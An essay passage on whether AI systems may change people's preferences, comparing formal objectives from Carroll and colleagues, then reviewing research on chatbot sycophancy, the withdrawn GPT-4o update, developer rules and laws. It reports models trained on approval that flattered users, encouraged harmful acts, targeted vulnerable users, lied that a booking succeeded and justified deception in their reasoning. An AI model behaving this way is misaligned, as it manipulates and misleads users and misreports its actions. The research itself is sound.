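That comes to −100 for one week, 0 for two, +100 for three and +5,000 for a year. Leaving her alone always scores 0, so changing her scores higher once H exceeds 2.

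Even if she objected much more strongly and scored the first week at −10,000, changing her would give a higher total score once the AI planned more than 101 weeks ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the person has two possible states and cannot return from the second. If the long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The penalty for making it occurs only once, while the higher scores continue indefinitely.

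The beekeeper could exaggerate her objection. To block a one-year plan, she would have to score the first week below −5,100. But her changed self could exaggerate too, so each would always have a reason to exaggerate further.

Adding up scores this way can even override a preference that both selves share. In another example from the same paper, the original self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Over three weeks, leaving the person alone scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing her for two weeks and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self scores everything higher. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect what both selves want. A hedonist might side with the AI if the scores measured pleasure, but he would have to show that the two selves use the same scale.

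### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others. The table below applies all eight to the beekeeper and to a woman who has already had a week of bliss and wants more. Both cases assume that the AI is planning several weeks ahead and that the person returns to their old self if the AI stops.

| Objective | Whose scores count | She now refuses | She has already changed |
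|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each week | Change her if H is more than 2 | Continue |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Change her | Continue |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave her alone | Continue |
| Natural shifts reward | The self she would have been that week without the AI | Leave her alone | One more week, then stop |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self living through each week, but the AI may not alter how she would have developed | Leave her alone | Stop |
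| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next week only | Leave her alone | Continue |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Leave her alone | Stop |

Final reward is the most permissive rule. The self at the end scores the whole period, including the weeks before she existed, so H weeks of bliss earn 100H. Even one week earns +100, so under this rule the AI should change the beekeeper at once. The rule is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight, but, like later consent, it doesn't account for the possibility that the AI produced the hindsight.

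Initial reward protects her, because H weeks of bliss earn −100H. But if the AI starts with a woman who has already changed, it protects her new preferences just as firmly. If a power cut returned her to her old self and she begged to stay out, the AI would put her back, because its goal is still to satisfy the preferences she had when it started. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial reward can also push people away from who they were. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. An AI that served his initial wishes would turn him into a poet and keep him one, even though his new self scored every step at −10.

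Under natural shifts reward, the AI leaves the beekeeper alone because she would have kept refusing bliss without its influence. If she would have come to want bliss on her own after five years, the AI would score the later years by that wish. The rule gives no credit for helping her become wiser than she would have been anyway. The constrained version forbids the AI to alter her development at all, so it rules out good teaching as well as manipulation.

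A myopic AI can't accept a loss this week for the sake of later gains, so it leaves the beekeeper alone. But it would give her anything she liked this week, even something that left her craving more the next. Carroll and colleagues compare this to clickbait, which scores well at first and then makes people lose trust in the system's recommendations. Privileged reward works well if we choose the right self, but we were trying to work out which self that is.

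Under ParetoUD, their own proposal, a plan passes only if every self the person could become scores it at least as high as doing nothing. If several plans pass, the AI picks one where no other passing plan would be better for one self without being worse for another. The beekeeper's present self scores any amount of bliss below 0, so only inaction passes. The rule sometimes allows influence. In one example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

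Requiring unanimity among a person's selves favours whichever self would exist if the AI did nothing. For the woman who has already changed, doing nothing ends her bliss, which she scores at 100 a week. If the device ran by itself until the AI switched it off, doing nothing would keep her in it, and her old self could not get her out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as inaction. Kanwal and Tran think the rule would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. That seems right, since most people could become someone who objected to almost any plan.

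### The same numbers can describe a welcome change

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is too tired to want it. Carroll and colleagues point out that her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Both cases have two states and two actions, the actions move the person between the states in the same way, and the scores are the same.

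A patient with depression might likewise score each week of treatment at −100 beforehand and at +100 once it has started to work. An AI that decided by these scores alone would have to either treat the patient and wirehead the beekeeper or do neither.

One could reply that the description leaves too much out. The patient's illness may have impaired her ability to decide, and treatment could restore it, whereas the beekeeper's refusal isn't a symptom of anything. Carroll and colleagues accept that we could in principle add these facts to the model, but doubt that anyone could get everything relevant into scores that an AI learns from people. They also prove that once we have chosen an objective, we can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function, if necessary by letting the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. So we can express the difference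 between therapy and wireheading mathematically, but only after someone has decided what it is.

### Wishes about wishes

The beekeeper could say that she doesn't want to become someone who wants bliss. The model can't directly record this, because its scores apply to the AI's actions and not to the change from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation. Franklin and colleagues think that any ethics of changing people's preferences has to include such "meta-preferences". They add "preference-change preferences", which concern how one's preferences are formed. For example, the beekeeper may not mind if a good argument changes her mind about bliss, but she may object strongly if an electric current does it during the night.

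For her, both kinds of wish count against changing her secretly, but they could count the other way for someone else. Someone raised in a family that thought pleasure was sinful might refuse the device out of guilt and also wish to be rid of the guilt. The AI could then offer to help with the guilt. It should not assume that the person also wants the device, because they may still turn it down once the guilt is gone.

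A person's wishes about what to want can't always settle whether an AI may change their preferences. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak wish of this kind should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who loves gambling and vaguely wishes he didn't has not asked anyone to cure him. They also question the common idea that a person's true preferences are those she would have after calm, fully informed reflection. Some people think they see most clearly when they are deeply moved, so an AI that treats a person's calm preferences as the true ones is taking a side on a disputed question.

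The AI could also change her wishes about her wishes, so that she wanted bliss and was glad to want it. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues describe, argues that we can use second-order preferences to judge a change in ordinary ones as long as the two don't change together. An AI with access to her brain could easily change both at once, so we would have to judge by the wishes she had before the AI influenced her. But if we never let her revise those, we return to using initial reward, with its risk of lock-in. It would be better to let her revise them by methods she already accepts, such as talking to her sister or reading about the device.

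Franklin and colleagues also report an argument that hidden methods violate autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This rules out secretly applying the current at night, but the AI might try to get round the argument by telling the beekeeper the next morning. She would then understand why she wanted the device, but she would still want it. The AI therefore has to tell her before it changes her preferences, while she can still refuse.

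### Past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that someone whose choice will change her values should take a weighted average of what her different selves value. If the beekeeper gives her present self a weight of w and her changed self the rest, a week of bliss scores

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100(1 − 2w).

With w at 0.7, the week scores −40 and she should refuse. With w at 0.4, it scores +20 and she should accept.

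The answer therefore depends on who sets the weights and when. If the beekeeper always gives a weight of 0.7 to her current self, she refuses today. After one week of bliss, that weight goes to her new self and the next week scores +40, so a single week in the device would reverse her decision and keep her there. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if people reassess them at each decision.

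They also doubt that a person's weights are separate from her scores. When the beekeeper scored bliss at −100, she presumably knew that she would be happy with it afterwards and decided that this did not matter much. If the AI averages her −100 with the +100 of the woman she would become, it counts that woman's happiness twice. Pettigrew's proposal also concerns people making their own decisions, so it gives an AI no authority to choose the beekeeper's weights for her.

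In a 2022 paper on nudging, Pettigrew offers a test that suits an AI better. L. A. Paul and Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off in their own later judgement. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce that favourable judgement, and proposes that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The beekeeper disapproves beforehand, so the AI may not change her. But a patient whose depression has taken away her capacity to decide may also disapprove beforehand, so the test needs an exception for people who lack that capacity.

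### How the change comes about

The researcher Nora Ammann calls the underlying question the problem of legitimate value change. An AI can't just aim to leave people's values as they are, because many changes are welcome and some influence is unavoidable. One natural approach is to look at how a change happens and how much control the person has over it.

Suppose the beekeeper has a friend who uses a mild version of the device. They argue about it for a year, then the beekeeper tries it for an afternoon, goes home, and eventually decides she was wrong. In another version of the story, she wakes up one morning wanting it. She might want the same things from then on in both versions, but in the first she knew what was happening, could have stopped at any point, and can explain why she changed her mind. This seems to be the difference we care about. It would be harder to detect if the AI had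 introduced her to the friend, chosen what they both read, and predicted the result, because she would still feel that she had made up her own mind.

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, a way to train an AI so that it gets no credit for effects that pass through parts of the world it should not try to control, such as a person's wishes. An action can affect the beekeeper's scores by changing her circumstances or by changing her wishes, and the AI would get credit only for the first kind of effect. It would keep scoring bliss by the wishes she would have had without its influence, which gives −100 a week, so it would gain nothing by making her want bliss.

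This removes the AI's motive for changing her, but the AI can still change her by accident. Perhaps it plays her soothing music every evening because she enjoys it, and after a year she is too restless without it to sit and watch the hives. The AI didn't intend this, but it had no reason to avoid it. Farquhar and his co-authors assume that unintended changes will usually be fairly harmless, but Carroll and colleagues note a counterexample in their own simulated recommender system. The method also gives the AI no credit for welcome changes, such as teaching her to enjoy a new kind of music.

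### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran think that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that designers should try to govern it. They divide preferences into four layers. On a cold morning, the beekeeper might want to stay in bed, have a goal of checking the hives before noon, think of herself as a beekeeper, and value looking after living things. In their proposal, "constructive alignment", the AI tries to improve her wellbeing within several limits on how it may change her.

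One limit concerns inner coherence, or how well the layers fit together. The AI measures the conflict between them at each step and must keep the total below a set level. This would stop it from giving the beekeeper a craving for bliss while she still thought of herself as someone who would never use the device. But the limit is easier to meet if the AI changes everything at once. Suppose that slow persuasion would cause her 5 units of conflict a week for ten weeks, while changing all four layers overnight would cause none. If the limit is 20 units and later conflict counts as much as earlier conflict, persuasion would exceed it with a total of 50, so the AI could change all four layers overnight but could not slowly persuade her.

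Another limit, based on reflective endorsement, requires the AI to keep a person's dissatisfaction with what has happened below a set level, judged by the preferences she has at the end. This could stop the AI from indulging a short-term want that she will regret. But like final reward, it does not protect the beekeeper, because by the end she would love her new life.

Besides these two limits, Kanwal and Tran want to restrict how far the AI may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, guard against manipulation, and make sure that the AI's influence leaves people with more power over their lives. These restrictions provide nearly all of the beekeeper's protection. A cap on how far her wishes may move would rule out the overnight change, but it would have to apply to the total change and not just to each week's, or the AI could still change her completely in small steps. The same cap could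 also hinder education or therapy that changed someone deeply with her full agreement.

Letting her decide how much influence she accepts would help. She could tell the AI that it may answer any question about the device and argue with her once a year, but may not raise the subject when she is lonely or do anything to her brain while she sleeps. She could loosen these rules after a delay long enough for a passing mood to end. The AI should ask her for the rules before it tries to change her mind about anything, because if it had already manipulated her, it could have shaped the rules too.

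## Do present AI systems please people at their own expense, and what do the rules say?

Nobody has built an AI that could give the beekeeper permanent bliss. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots that developers train partly on whether people like the answers. If people like some answers that are bad for them, this training could produce a much milder version of the same problem. Flattery is a weak form of artificial pleasure, since it makes someone feel she has done well whether or not she has.

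### What approval rewards

A language model first learns to write from a huge body of text, and its developer then trains it to give better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual method. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can include whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

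In an invented example, 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they were right in a quarrel. If it answers honestly, 600 give it a thumbs-up, compared with 700 if it tells everyone they were right. Training on these ratings alone would push the model towards agreeing with everyone, even if 200 of them later lost a friend, because the training data wouldn't include those losses. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

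In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on user feedback and found that within a few rounds it was doing harmful things that won approval. The model, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had behaved safely in almost all their tests before this training. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. In conversations modelled on therapy, the trained model encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told the customer that the flight was booked, since the customer couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

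In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. Encouraging everyone would win approval from only 20 users in 1,000, but a model that can identify those 20 from what they say about themselves can please all 1,000. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

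Attempts to fix this only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the booking assistant from lying about flights, but the assistant then learned to talk customers out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

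The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive people for their own supposed benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, but the result still suggests that people can't reliably recognise a benevolent AI by its stated motives.

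All the users were simulated, and the researchers had set them up to reward bad advice. The experiment is therefore evidence of what training on bad feedback can do, but not of how often real users give such feedback.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A real case occurred five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most users, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that day and began restoring the previous version the next day.

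The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the ratings probably weren't the only cause. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

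Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It made the same mistake as an AI that assumes something benefits people because they want it. Someone wireheaded into permanent bliss would have no complaint to make, but these users could easily notice what was happening, and many complained within days.

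### People prefer the model that agrees with them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer of every selected post to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The forum's users can make mistakes, but they are unlikely to have been wrong about half of these posts.

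Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a reply that supported them or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. People who got support were more convinced that they were right, by 62, 43 and 25 per cent in the three experiments, and less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference.

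In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report that people rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot called it objective and fair about as often as people who had talked to the other one. Many thought they were getting an honest opinion, so they were not knowingly choosing flattery over honesty.

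The live experiment's numbers are hard to apply to ordinary chatbots because the researchers told the flattering model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other model to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second model was therefore no more honest than the first. Some of the difference may come from the harsh model making people feel worse about themselves, and some of the preference for flattery may be a preference for not being told off. The researchers also measured repair by asking people straight afterwards what they intended to do, and did not check who apologised.

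*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about questionable personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The paper's title gives the main finding. If this holds up, flattery may do some of its harm by making time with other people feel like more effort, which users' ratings of the chatbot would not measure.

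This resembles wireheading, because the user gets to feel she is right whether or not she is. But the pleasure is slight, and she can still close the chat and call her sister. Much of the harm also falls on the sister, who doesn't get an apology. An AI that weighed only the user's feelings during the conversation would ignore that harm, though a hedonistic utilitarian would count it.

### How Claude's users rated being led

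Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic. To avoid reading private conversations, the team had another version of Claude classify them. On a test set, its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time.

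The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really hers, or with actions that didn't fit her values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are or what she did next. The most common severe form, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these.

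Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software. In some conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed they were under surveillance. In others, it declared a partner toxic, or wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. The false beliefs usually came from users, who asked Claude to confirm them, got its agreement, and built on it.

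To see how users felt about this, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted against their own values, probably because people tend to notice this. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote came back and said things like "it wasn't me".

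This is some evidence for the worry about later approval, since people who had come to believe something false were pleased with the conversation that led them there. The evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer, and users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for disempowerment in rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not say why.

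More reassuringly, selecting answers with a standard preference model made disempowering ones neither much more common nor much rarer. Developers use these models, which are trained to predict which answers people will prefer, to score answers in training. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts that invited bad answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the model scored highest. So the scores of a preference model trained for honesty and harmlessness seem to favour disempowering answers less than users' ratings do, though they don't favour the alternatives either.

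People can rely on Claude without being harmed. Sharma and colleagues point out that adults sometimes defer to others willingly, and that losing a skill doesn't matter if they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. For example, someone who has Claude write her complaint to the water company has probably lost nothing she cares about.

### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

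If chatbots worked like the electrodes in Olds's rats, people might want them more while enjoying them less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activity of a Meta model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked as if they cared about the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation with one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

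The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones.

Wanting, by contrast, seemed to increase. People with a warm version were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they felt less understood. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. The researchers classified 23 per cent of all participants as coming to want the AI more while liking it less.

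That figure needs to be compared with chance. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether their wanting and their liking had each gone up or down, so if both had changed at random, about 25 per cent would have landed in each group. The difference between the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting it more and liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects instead of politics, it was one more in every 11.

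"Wanting" also overstates what the researchers measured, which was sadness at the end of a conversation. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it. At the end, 44 per cent chose to say an optional goodbye, even though it took some time. They may have done so out of attachment, or out of politeness after a month of daily chats.

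Using a warm chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects in either direction. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

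The trial found a faint version of the separation between wanting and liking. Unlike with brain stimulation, more was not always better. The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. But the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the version with the strongest effects, so a developer who adjusted warmth by how much people liked the first conversation could end up at that level unintentionally.

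### Loneliness, relief and a year on Character.AI

Some people benefit from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People seemed to benefit mainly from feeling heard. In another study, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt better than students who didn't have the app.

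The review also describes a study in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had briefly met face to face. An AI might still help a lonely man more by introducing him to a neighbour willing to text him every day than by talking to him itself.

Longer studies give more reason to worry, but their causes are harder to establish. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for the many who dropped out, but they did not assign anyone to use the service, so something else could explain the result. The end of a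 marriage, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

Both sets of results may be right about different people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that AI companions can relieve an isolated person's loneliness in the moment, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people who lack human support. Isolated people often lack that support, so the person who gains most from a chatbot this week may also most need monitoring over the year. Such a person resembles Portenoy's patient more than a typical user does, but can be persuaded to stop, and nothing in their brain forces them to continue.

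### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should care about people's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now, and should avoid flattery and fostering excessive reliance. It allows reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

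Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. We go back to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This is close to the difference between liking and wanting. Anthropic also rules out white lies and manipulation, and says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling her about, something has probably gone wrong. But it calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and when an adult wants to do something legal that endangers only himself, it wants Claude to generally err on the side of his autonomy.

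OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for how models behave. The December 2025 version says that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. When someone asks for criticism of his work, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also says that it will not allow its models to be used to manipulate people on a large scale or undermine their autonomy. In October 2025, it added a section on real-world ties, which tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch that section off.

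The two documents mostly agree, although Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment and OpenAI more on a ranking of instructions. Neither document guarantees that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and OpenAI had not tested whether the update complied.

### What the laws forbid

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's aim or just its effect. A separate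 ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again with significant harm as a condition. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble comes close to addressing wireheading. It warns that brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give more control over what a person experiences. It says the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, that a patient has explicitly agreed to. An AI that secretly ran a current through the beekeeper's brain until she wanted the device would probably break this law, provided the court agreed that bliss was a significant harm, which a hedonist judge might not accept.

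California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over a continuing relationship. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. Operators must also publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a child, they must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not restrict flattery, and it gives adults little beyond notice that the chatbot isn't human and some protection in a crisis.

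China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than the European or Californian law. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction a design goal. They would have had to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when someone showed extreme emotion or addiction, and remind all users, including adults, to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Users also had to be able to leave easily, so a companion could not plead with someone to stay.

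### A man who wants praise and a woman who refuses it

Suppose the boatbuilder, instead of asking for permanent bliss, asks a chatbot to praise everything he shows it. The beekeeper asks hers never to flatter her. Both are competent adults, and neither is in any crisis. The rules would treat them roughly like this:

| Rules | Constant praise for the boatbuilder | No flattery for the beekeeper |
|---|---|---|
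| Anthropic's constitution | Warmth and true compliments, but no sincere lies | She can ask for blunt feedback |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A friendly tone, but honest criticism when he asks for it | Close to the default |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Legal unless it deceives or manipulates him into significant harm | No general right to candour |
| California's SB 243 | Legal | No right to candour |
| China's draft rules | Legal, with breaks and checks on dependence | Some protection against manipulation |

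The developers' rules are stricter than the laws in his case, and it is not obvious that they should be. If he says, "Tell me it's wonderful, whatever you think," the chatbot doesn't deceive him by complying, just as an actor doesn't deceive an audience. Anthropic's constitution applies its ban on lying to sincere statements, not to role-play that the user has set up. On that reading, Claude could play an adoring fan while he sands a hull, and he would get a mild artificial pleasure to which he had validly consented.

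The praise becomes a problem when he starts to rely on it. After three months, he might ask whether his new keel is sound enough to sell, and no longer clearly remember that he asked to be praised. Cheng's participants could not reliably tell flattery from an objective opinion, even without three months to get used to it. The chatbot should therefore drop the role whenever he seems to be making a decision, and in this case tell him that the keel is too light. It should do the same if he describes an argument with his son and asks who was right, since his son never agreed to the arrangement.

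The beekeeper's request looks easier, and both companies would honour it in principle. But a chatbot could misread "never flatter me" as "always find fault". It would then resemble the harsh model in Cheng's live experiment, and she might give up on a good plan for her hives. She wants to know when something is good as well as when it isn't. She also has no easy way to check that she is getting this, because a skilful flatterer could praise her for how well she takes criticism.

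If a user asks a chatbot not to flatter her and it does so anyway, neither the European nor the Californian law is likely to help unless something worse follows. Her protection depends almost entirely on the company's own rules, which the company can change. That seems too weak, because the law gives a competent patient a firm right to refuse an operation, and respecting a refusal of flattery would cost a company very little.

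### Too much protection or too little?

Some people think companies already protect adults too much. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users missed the older model's warmth that the company soon brought it back for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Some of those users said they had lost a friend. They knew it was a machine and still wanted it after trying the alternative, so their choice was better informed than that of most people who ask for artificial pleasure. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others, and he promised to "treat adult users like adults".

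This complaint has some force. The trials don't show that a warm chatbot harms the average adult, and a company that takes one away is overriding a clear preference on uncertain evidence. A soft paternalist could still ask whether the attachment was voluntary, since the product helped to create it, but dogs also help to create their owners' attachment to them. The Model Spec's rule on emotional reliance is harder to defend for a housebound man who has thought about his options and prefers the chatbot, because he can't opt out of the rule.

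Relying on what people would endorse on reflection is difficult because Claude has to guess what that is. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own value judgments for theirs, even when it is trying to help. Measuring people's dependence, as China's draft required, also means monitoring their moods, and a lonely man might reasonably prefer the risk of addiction to having a company assess his feelings every evening. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that California's SB 243 was too broad and would restrict speech. Business groups complained that it would burden general-purpose models.

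Others think the rules protect too little. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, and from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed this requirement, and several child-safety and medical groups, including Common Sense Media, withdrew their support. Under the final law, chatbots must remind children to take a break every three hours, but operators can still design them to make children want to come back.

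Article 5 has a similar gap. It suits cases where one person suffers badly, but the harms in these studies are mostly small and spread over many people. If flattery makes 10 million users slightly less likely to apologise, it may end thousands of friendships without any one user being able to show that a chatbot was the cause. The same gap applies to the warm chatbots in the British trial, which left some people wanting more of something they liked less but would almost certainly be legal everywhere.

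Rules on design would meet both complaints better than rules on what adults may ask for. A law could forbid developers to train a model on momentary approval without also checking how its users are doing weeks later. It could also require them to test for sycophancy before each release and publish the results. These rules would have stopped the GPT-4o update, or at least made OpenAI explain why it went ahead. The boatbuilder could still ask for praise, because the law would restrict only what companies do to create demand.

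## How could one AI serve both those who want artificial pleasure and those who do not?

The simplest answer is to give each person what they choose. A boatbuilder who wants artificial pleasure would get it, with breaks to reconsider, and a beekeeper who doesn't want it would keep her hives. This would probably be enough if they lived alone on separate islands.

But they live in the same town, so one person's choice can affect the other. The energy that runs his device could have heated her house. If most of her neighbours connect to devices too, the choir will lose singers and the café will close. Her sister might also connect and stop phoning her. Children will grow up in both ways of life without having chosen either.

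### Communities that people can leave

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which describes the experience machine, ends with a proposal for people who disagree about how to live. Nozick lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and does not believe that one kind of society could be best for all of them. He suggests a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, and nobody may impose theirs on anyone else. A community can have strict rules. A commune, for example, can require its members to share or leave. A central authority stops communities from invading each other and enforces everyone's right to leave.

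An AI could be that authority. The beekeeper's village could ban the device on land its members own jointly, and the boatbuilder would have to move to use it. Neither could extend their village's rules to the whole society.

Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopians. Imperialists would force everyone into one pattern of life, missionaries only try to persuade everyone, and "existential" utopians just want their own pattern to be available. An AI that followed hedonistic utilitarianism would be an imperialist, so its builders could not safely put it in charge of the framework. Missionaries may try to win the beekeeper over, but the AI should stop them from using manipulation that it may not use itself.

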